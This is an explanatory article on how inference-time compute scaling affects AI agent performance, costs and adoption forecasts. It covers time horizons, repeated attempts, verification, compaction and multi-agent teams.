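# Inference-time compute scaling and its effect on AI agent capability and adoption timelines

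## What inference compute is and why it bears on forecasts

Inference compute is the computation a finished AI model uses each time it works on a task, whereas training compute is the computation a developer uses once to create the model. Since late 2024, developers have improved their systems' performance partly by using more inference compute on each task, which researchers call inference scaling or test-time scaling. A system can write out longer reasoning before it answers, work for longer with tools, attempt the same problem many times, or divide the problem among many copies of itself. Each of these methods costs money every time it is used. Forecasters who extrapolate from test scores therefore may not know whether a higher score came from a better model or from more spending per task. A gain from more spending is much weaker evidence of when employers will be able to afford the work.

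### Tokens, training and use

A language model handles text as tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the model processes the user's prompt once at the start, then needs a further pass through the network for every token it generates. These passes must happen in sequence because each depends on the token before it. The software caches intermediate results for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With that cache, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the speed at which chips can fetch stored data from memory usually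 limits generation more than their speed at arithmetic does.

The number of arithmetic operations is still a convenient measure of inference compute. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) counts about two operations per token for each parameter in use (parameters are the numbers set during training), plus a term that grows with the length of the text. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that each new token takes roughly 12d² + 2dn operations in each layer of the network, where d is the width of the model's internal vectors and n is the number of tokens already present. Because the second term grows with n, a token late in a long run takes more operations to produce than one near the beginning. The second term overtakes the first once n exceeds 6d, which is 60,000 tokens for a width of 10,000.

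Training uses the same forward pass and adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A training token therefore takes about three times as much computation as a generated one. Leaving aside the length term and the later stages of training, training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much computation as generating 30 trillion. The developer can spread the training computation over every later use of the model, so each use's share shrinks as usage grows, but every generated token requires new computation.

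In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time on the job. A tenfold larger training run makes each later use somewhat more expensive, because the resulting model usually has more parameters, whereas tenfold inference spending multiplies the cost of every use by ten. But as Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, users can adjust inference spending to the task, spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question, which a larger training run does not allow.

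Until 2024 most of the growth in compute went into training. Ord cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train the largest language models rose about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Late in 2024 press reports described disappointing returns from models much larger than GPT-4, though Ord concedes that people in the field dispute this reading. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The announcement included two charts showing that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 followed within months. For Grok 4, in mid-2025,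 xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the original training. Users can now set the amount of reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of effort, from low to max.

### Agents and token budgets

The forecasts discussed here mostly concern agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that acts, observes the result and adapts what it does next. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model, runs the tools specified in the model's output (such as a web search or a program) and feeds the results back in. This loop repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out.

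This loop uses far more tokens than the finished work contains, because every call to the model includes the earlier history again. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls with an average of 50,000 tokens of history, for a total of 5 million input tokens, and writes 100,000 tokens. At the November 2026 prices on the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the output costs $4. The input costs $40 if the provider processes all of it from scratch, and about $1 if nearly all of it comes from the cache.

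Whoever runs the agent usually sets a token budget, the largest number of tokens the agent may use on one task before the harness stops it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens toward the budget, which ranged from 5 million to 30 million per attempt in the main experiment. Since no model could hold that much text at once, the harness replaced older parts of the history with a summary. Serial scaling spends the budget on one long attempt, while parallel scaling spreads it over several separate attempts.

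### How researchers fit a time horizon

Many forecasts rest on a measure called the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. To these results they fitted a curve for each agent:

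probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The two unknowns, h and β, come from the fit. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

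The 80% horizons in the study were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by about 0.55, so the curve predicts 65% success at one hour, 35% at four hours and 20% at ten. The 80% and 20% points are both a factor of five from two hours because the formula has too few parameters to fit short and long tasks separately.

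Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, reaching 110 minutes with o3. Extrapolating this trend, they projected that it would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The overall trend is more certain than the estimate for any single model. One of the study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and said the error bars should be taken at face value. The estimates also assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which is not true over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes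 between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not challenge the exponential growth itself. The test also lacks enough long tasks to measure the longest horizons, and since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

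The horizon measures task difficulty, though readers often take it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% figure is a success rate across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR limits the tokens and time for every attempt and checks afterwards whether the token budget was sufficient. A published horizon therefore reflects some level of inference spending, which the usual plot of horizon against release date does not show.

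### Reading a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

To show how scores depend on spending, researchers draw a capability curve, with the score on the vertical axis and the inference compute allowed on the horizontal axis. The horizontal axis is almost always logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and $1 to $10 takes up as much room as $100 to $1,000. A straight line on such a chart shows steady progress only in the sense that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor.

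Suppose a system scores 30% at $1 a task, 40% at $10, 50% at $100 and 60% at $1,000. These points lie on a straight line when cost is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The first ten-point gain cost an extra $9, the second $90 and the third $900, each ten times more than the last. A line twice as steep would show a twenty-point gain for each tenfold increase in spending, but each of those gains would still cost ten times more than the last. The formula is score = a + b × log₁₀(compute), so the gain from one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

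Ord applies this to OpenAI's early results in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025). The o1 chart was roughly straight, but so are charts from experiments that run a model hundreds of times and keep the best answer. A straight line therefore cannot show that a system does better than brute force. Nor can the line stay straight indefinitely, because scores cannot pass 100%. Most of the straight part lies between about 20% and 80%, after which the curve flattens into a plateau, where more compute barely raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau can also be an artefact of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, without which the curve would have kept rising.

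Comparing two models requires comparing their whole curves. A curve further to the left means the same scores at lower cost. Ord considers a steeper curve or a higher plateau a better sign, because it changes what further spending can achieve. OpenAI's o3 results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, did not allow such a comparison, because OpenAI published no scores for o3 and o1 at the same cost. The most expensive version of o3 scored 88%, compared with 32% for o1, but it used more than 1,000 times the compute of the cheapest o1 version. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the puzzles. Solving each puzzle with o3 cost about $3,000, compared with about $3 for an untrained person.

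### Three reasons why an agent's bill rises

An AI agent's bill can be large for different reasons, so a large bill alone doesn't show that the agent is brute-forcing its way to a result. Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by Redwood Research in February 2026, separates two causes that people often confuse. The agent may be doing a larger job, which would also have taken a person longer and cost more, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for the second. The price of each token is a third cause, and it can change even if the agent's behaviour doesn't.

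The three fit into one product:

bill = human hours the task takes × tokens per human hour × price per token

The cost ratio is the agent's bill for a task divided by what a person would be paid to do it. The length of the task cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the person's wage and the agent's cost per hour of human work. Suppose an agent uses 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person one hour, at an average of $10 per million, and the person costs $60 an hour. The bill is $10 and the ratio is one sixth. If the agent uses 8 million tokens on an eight-hour task, the bill rises to $80 but the ratio stays the same. If it uses 8 million tokens on the one-hour task, the bill is also $80, which is more than the person's $60. Whether agents' cost per hour of human work has been rising is disputed.

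Token prices have risen for some new models and fallen for others. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* reported that GPT-5.2 cost 40% more per token than GPT-5. Anthropic cut the price of output from $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 to $40 for Fable 5.2. Token prices are a weak guide to the cost of a task, because models differ in how many tokens they need. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, which, if true, could lower the cost of a task even at a higher price per token.

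### Three dates

The question "When will AI be able to do this job?" has at least three answers. The capability date is when an agent can do a task at any price. The cost date is when an agent can do it for less than a human would charge (a cost ratio below one). The adoption date is when organisations widely use agents for it.

Inference scaling can widen the gap between the capability date and the cost date. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagines that a model could do human-level work for 10 cents an hour, and that companies would rush to give it all kinds of jobs. At $10,000 an hour, the same ability might change little at first. Ord then supposes that developers expected to reach some future level of ability by training on 10,000 times more compute, but reach it purely through inference instead. Work that would have cost $1 an hour then costs $10,000. This case is deliberately extreme,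 since it assumes that training stops contributing altogether and that inference replaces it one for one. But it shows how heavy spending on inference can bring the capability date forward while the cost date still depends on prices falling. Chip supply matters too, because if each task needs 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks at once.

Time horizons and benchmark scores at large inference budgets are evidence about the capability date, though they can suggest too late a date if performance is still rising at the largest budget tested. They are much weaker evidence about adoption. METR's tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, while most jobs depend on background knowledge and on other people. The METR author also notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Token prices leave out the cost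 of the time spent checking an agent's output.

The dates need not come in that order either. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the normal price. A firm in a hurry may well pay more for an agent than for a person, and so adopt the agent before the cost date.

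## How a single agent turns more compute into better results

A single agent can use extra tokens to write a longer chain of thought, take more actions, revise its work after feedback, or start over several times and keep one result. Most agents combine several of these methods in one run. The methods fail for different reasons, so the value of a bigger token budget depends on which of them a task needs and whether the result can be checked.

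### Longer chains of thought

One pass through the network can do only a limited amount of calculation, enough to recall 7 × 8 but usually not enough to multiply two eight-digit numbers. Once a reasoning model has written down a partial product, every later pass can use that number, so less calculation remains. A longer chain of reasoning also lets the model try another method after finding that one fails. Snell and colleagues (2024) reported that longer reasoning can improve performance more than adding parameters, a result cited in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

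Harder problems need longer chains of reasoning, but the extra length does not fully make up for the difficulty. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models of several sizes, all trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, using arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled size. For a given model, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with problem size, while output length grew as a power law. If a model solved 80% of problems of size 10, exponential decay would mean it solved 64% at size 20 and 41% at size 40, despite writing more on each. Larger models could handle larger problems, but the gains diminished as model size increased, and larger models did not consistently use fewer tokens.

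A chain of thought also fails if the budget runs out before the model writes an answer. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. With a limit of 4,000 tokens the model never finished, and with 8,000 it finished 5% of the time. The researchers also tried cutting the reasoning off at the limit and making the model answer. At 4,000 tokens this raised accuracy by 56 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by only 9 points on the AIME. The model had often already reasoned enough to answer the science questions, so much of the apparent benefit of a larger budget there came from letting it finish, while the AIME problems needed the additional reasoning.

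### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant statements, such as ones about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, and it improved on the Python version when the researchers set the model to reason for longer.

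To vary the length of reasoning, the researchers either requested a certain amount or sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. With five distractors, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer, but only with the second method. That is weaker evidence that length causes the errors, since an attempt may run longer because it has already gone wrong. Opus 4's accuracy declined with both methods, which is stronger evidence.

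The reasoning traces suggest several causes. Models tended to work through every piece of information in the prompt, and a longer chain gives them more opportunity to do so. In many traces from the fruit problems, the model reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant figures. Training may also have led models to apply complicated solutions to problems that look familiar. One question opened like the birthday paradox ("In a room of n people...") and then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often applied the mathematics of the real paradox. o3's accuracy rose when added distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

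In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated best with the real grades (0.73), and without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions tracked study hours fairly closely. With more reasoning, its predictions shifted towards sleep and stress, which are plausible explanations but weaker predictors. The prompt contained no data to check those explanations against. When the researchers added examples of other students with their grades, most of the problem disappeared.

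Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the effect, so the results do not show how common it is. The effect did not appear on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, and the models tested date from mid-2025. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports the same problem in models that answer questions about sound. After training that rewarded the reasoning process, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of 77.1%, though at only 35 to 40 tokens. Still, the result suggests that the harm comes at least partly from how developers train models to reason, and that they can reduce it.

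### Longer runs and compaction

A longer run of actions gives the model facts it could not get by reasoning from the prompt alone, such as file contents, search results and error messages. The extra tokens also fill the context window, the most text a model can process at once, and make every later call more expensive.

Compaction deals with both problems. When the history approaches a set length, the harness has the model write a summary of the goal, the work done, the findings and the remaining steps. The harness then deletes the older messages, and the agent continues from the summary and the most recent exchanges. An agent that compacts at 100,000 tokens sends at most about that much history per call, however long it runs.

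In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to reasoning without tools. Their model reasons up to a fixed limit, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, discards the reasoning and begins the next round with only the problem and the summary. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way with a budget of 16,000 tokens. On problems from HMMT, a university-run contest for high-school students, its accuracy rose from 40% at 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% at about 500,000. On a second set of competition problems, it rose from 41% to 58% at 256,000 tokens.

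Wu and colleagues give two reasons why this works. Each round is no longer than those the model practised in training, whereas one uninterrupted chain that exceeds its training length tends to become wordy and repetitive. Models are also often better at reaching a correct solution from a summary of an earlier attempt than from scratch.

The weak point is the summary. If it leaves out a failed approach, the agent may try that approach again. If it records a guess as a finding, the agent loses the reasoning that could have exposed the guess. Something close to this second problem occurs in one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a puzzle that asks for a set of square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 once, with the smallest possible sum. After one round, the summary listed 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784 as the only valid set found in extensive trials, which does not prove that no better set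 exists. The model began the next round by checking the set instead of treating it as settled. A model that skips such checks can carry an early mistake through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Revision after feedback

In revision, the model receives its earlier attempt and information about what is wrong with it, such as a failed test, an error message or a reviewer's comment. It uses the extra tokens to find and fix the faulty part, which usually takes less compute than starting over. Revision works best when the feedback contains something the model could not have worked out from its own text, such as a test result showing what the program did. If the only feedback is the model's opinion of its own work, the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also prevent the model from noticing it.

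Zavidnyi and colleagues tested revision without feedback. They took a version of Qwen3.5-4B that they had trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, deleted its final answer, added the word "Wait" and had it continue, up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens per problem. Accuracy did not change on the AIME but rose by 2.7 points on the science questions and 5 points on a programming benchmark. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models gained more from large budgets when they restarted from a summary than when they verified or refined their own answers.

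Good feedback has a limit too. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass may still produce code that does not do what the user wanted. Researchers have measured the same problem with repeated attempts.

### Repeated attempts

Here the harness gives the same task to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

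P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1), the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts and 99.5% after fifty. The tenth attempt adds 3.9 percentage points and the fiftieth adds 0.06. If a reliable test can stop the process at the first success, the average number of attempts used under a limit of k is (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/p, which is just under ten for a limit of fifty.

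In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran an agent 250 times on each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs and requests from open-source software projects. Using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, the agent solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it solved 56% at least once, while the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Several attempts with a cheaper model can also cost less than one attempt with a more expensive model. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same harness, solved 26.7% for $51.

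But the gain was far smaller than the formula implies. With p = 0.159, the formula predicts that 25 attempts will solve 98.7% of problems, yet 250 attempts left 44% unsolved. The formula fails because p is an average over very different problems. Every attempt comes from the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge and the same tendency to misread a particular request. Suppose the model has a 50% chance on a fifth of the problems and no chance on the rest. The average is again 0.1, but ten attempts solve 20% of the problems instead of 65%, and further attempts solve no more. Similarly, Pythia, a family of older and smaller models, solved none of Brown and colleagues' competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

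*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyses the 250 runs and estimates that the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is proportional to k⁻⁰·¹². On that curve, ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share by about 24%, and halving it takes more than 300 times as many. If attempts were independent and every problem had the same probability p of being solved on each attempt, the unsolved share would fall exponentially.

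### Recognising a correct answer

A correct attempt is useful only if someone or something can identify it. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues used each project's automatic tests to do this, so any success counted. They also tried MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, where a user would have no such tests. A small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers then had to choose one answer per problem without knowing the solution, by taking either the most common answer or the one scored highest by a second model trained for that purpose. With these methods, the same increase in attempts raised accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

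Voting stops improving because it picks the model's most common answer, and a hundred attempts are usually enough to identify it. If that answer is wrong, voting over 10,000 attempts will still pick it. On more than half of these problems, the correct answer was among the attempts, but neither method selected it.

An automatic test helps only as much as it can be trusted. Suppose a test accepts every correct solution and also accepts 5% of wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is then

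p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

which is 95% for p = 0.5, 69% for p = 0.1 and 17% for p = 0.01. The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. More attempts make it likelier that some solution passes the test, but not that a solution which passes is right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took solutions to short programming problems that had passed a benchmark's standard tests and ran them through a much more thorough set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that failed. Several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts checked by the standard tests. This qualifies the hope, encouraged by Brown and colleagues' results, that a cheap model could replace a better one if it tried often enough.

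Accepting a wrong answer can also do harm. If a correct solution gains 1 and a faulty one loses c, accepting a solution is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. Problems that need many attempts are mostly those where each attempt is unlikely to be correct, so solutions that pass only after many attempts are the least trustworthy. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) confirms the pattern for mathematical reasoning. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and the share of false passes was larger for problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated that share.

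This limit mostly doesn't apply to formal proofs. A proof checker such as Lean rejects invalid proofs, so more attempts can only help. Tests for ordinary software cover some of what matters, and a business memo has no test at all. Spending the same budget on repeated attempts can therefore improve results a great deal in one of these fields and barely at all in another.

### Gains beyond the compute used in training

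Developers train a reasoning model with chains of thought up to some maximum length, and the model may or may not improve when it uses more tokens than that. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for Forethought, gives the example of a model whose chains of thought never exceeded 100,000 tokens in training. It may improve with more tokens up to 100,000 and then stop, or it may keep improving at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. If the model can extrapolate, anyone who can pay for the extra tokens can get better results from it, whereas otherwise better results require new training.

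A single very long training task should not count as the maximum, because a model learns little from one example. Tillman therefore measures from N, set so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. In Tillman's example, ordinary tasks take 10¹⁷ operations and one outlier takes 10²¹, as much as 10,000 ordinary tasks. With a million ordinary tasks, the outlier accounts for just under 1% of the total compute, so N stays at 10¹⁷.

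Tillman describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain past N divided by the gain predicted from the curve below N. Suppose a score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute and reaches 50% at N. The same trend would give 60% at 10N and 70% at 100N. If the score at 10N is 55%, it has gained 5 points instead of 10, so the slope is 0.5. If the score at 100N is 56%, it has gained 6 points instead of 20, so the slope over that range is 0.3. Tillman thinks many ceilings may be a thousand to a million times N, and expects the highest ceilings in fields where a model can recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics or hacking.

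Tillman sees fairly good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not reason usefully for longer than they had in training, and thinks developers began to master this extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Tests reported in *e3* (2025) support the first claim. Several open reasoning models gained virtually nothing on the AIME when their limit rose from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, which is about one and a half to two times their training budgets.

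Zavidnyi and colleagues showed how training can create such a limit. They gave Qwen3.5-4B further reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a cap of 8,000 tokens per attempt, and compared its AIME accuracy with that of the original model:

| Token limit in the test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| After training with an 8,000 cap | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

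Training with a cap on reasoning length raised scores by 41 points when the model was tested at 8,000 tokens but lowered them by 22 points at 64,000. During training, an attempt that hit the cap without an answer scored zero, however good its reasoning was, so only short solutions earned a reward. When the researchers trained on easier problems, which seldom need long reasoning, the gain shrank to 12 points and the loss to 7. The cap did little harm on tasks where the original model had been reasoning for too long. On a programming benchmark, the capped model scored 1 point lower at the largest budget and used about 8,000 tokens per problem instead of 38,000. These are small models with deliberately tight caps, so the experiment explains how a limit can arise but doesn't show that leading models have one.

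Wu and colleagues' summarising model is the clearest published case of getting past the limit, since it was still improving at about 30 times its training budget. That figure may somewhat overstate how far the model went beyond its training, because training reused stored summaries from earlier rounds, which gave the model practice at late stages of a long chain. Tillman expects further gains from better context management and from teams of agents.

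For leading models, the evidence of compute extrapolation is indirect. METR (2026) sees some reason to believe that new models gain disproportionately at high spending, reaching scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. When performance does not level off, METR considers a score at one fixed level of spending unsatisfactory and suggests reporting the return on additional spending. Compute extrapolation would produce rising returns at large budgets, but so would training on longer tasks. Only the developers know how much compute their training tasks used, so a score that is still climbing at 30 million tokens shows that a larger budget would help, but not whether the model is working beyond the amount of compute used in those tasks.

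## What many agents working together add

Several agents can share one task instead of each attempting all of it. Usually a lead agent splits the task into parts, gives each part to a subagent, and combines the results. Each subagent has its own context window, so the team can take in more text than a single agent could hold at once, and the subagents can work at the same time. But the team uses extra tokens to explain the parts, pass messages and merge the results.

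### How a lead agent divides the work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's research feature, which works this way. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The subagents search the web, assess what they find and return a summary. The lead agent then either writes the answer or creates more subagents to fill gaps. Once the answer is written, a separate agent adds the citations.

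A subagent works only from the instructions it receives, so vague instructions can lead to misdirected or duplicated work. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage. One researched the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early lead agents also created up to 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic added rules to the prompt: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

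When agents divide a task, every part usually has to succeed, whereas repeated attempts at the same task need only one success. If a task has 20 parts and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the lead agent can spot every faulty part and have it redone once, each part's chance rises to 99.75%, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to 95%. Much of a team's value therefore depends on whether someone can check the parts.

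Software is easier to check, but its parts have to fit together. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project to translate a body of mathematics from physics into a form that a computer can check. The lead agent typically ran three to five subagents at once and gave each separate files, because conflicting edits to the same file take a lot of work to reconcile. It then merged their changes and checked the combined result with a full build. The researchers had not told it to work this way.

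### What coordination costs

A team of agents can, in principle, use fewer tokens than a single agent. An agent that resends its history with each of 100 calls, adding 1,000 tokens each time, sends about 5 million tokens. Ten agents making ten calls each would send about half a million, because their histories stay short. The saving shrinks when parts of the task depend on each other, since each subagent then needs to know what the others have found. Subagents may also read the same files and repeat the same searches.

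Larger teams of agents tend to use more tokens. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave teams of 1 to 32 agents eight programming tasks, such as building an online shop. Total token use kept rising with team size. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose again, and the researchers treat the low point as the most efficient size. That measure makes large teams look more efficient than they are. If one agent uses 1 million tokens and a team of eight uses 4 million, tokens per agent have halved, but the task takes four times as many tokens. The token counts also don't show whether the larger teams wrote better software.

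The number of messages can grow faster than the number of agents. If any agent can message any other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, which is 28 for eight agents and 496 for 32. Routing all messages through a lead agent cuts the 496 links to 31, but work may then have to wait for the lead. Wu, Liang and Hu tested a design of this kind and found that its quality and token use were similar to those of other multi-agent systems, but it took longer.

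### A large gain with a larger budget

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the companies, but the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

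Multi-agent systems also used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents in Anthropic's data. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

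This correlation does not show that adding tokens to a given run would have improved it. But Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore measures the combined effect of using more tokens and organising the work differently. Anthropic cautioned that the approach makes economic sense only when the task is valuable enough, and that most coding tasks had less work that could be divided among agents than research did.

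### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two effects by giving every design the same prompts, tools and total budget. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team:

- In a centralised team, a lead agent directs the subagents and checks their work over several rounds.
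- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the subagents exchange messages.
- In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system joins their outputs together without a vote.

The table gives average scores across models. A few of the team scores are approximate because they come from percentage changes.

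| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
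| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Across all the benchmarks and designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%). Financial analysis gained the most because it is easy to split into separate tasks. A team could assign news, company filings and business operations to different agents, while a single agent searched for one thing after another and covered too little.

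The Minecraft tasks involve crafting objects, and each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

The budgets in this experiment were very small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns, with roughly 670 tokens for each, while a centralised team took about 28, with roughly 170 for each. Agents now often have millions of tokens per task, so messages need not crowd out reasoning as much. The losses from coordination may be smaller at those budgets, though splitting up a task that has to be done in order would still be wasteful. The two software benchmarks also used only 20 tasks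 each, too few to distinguish 52% from 51%.

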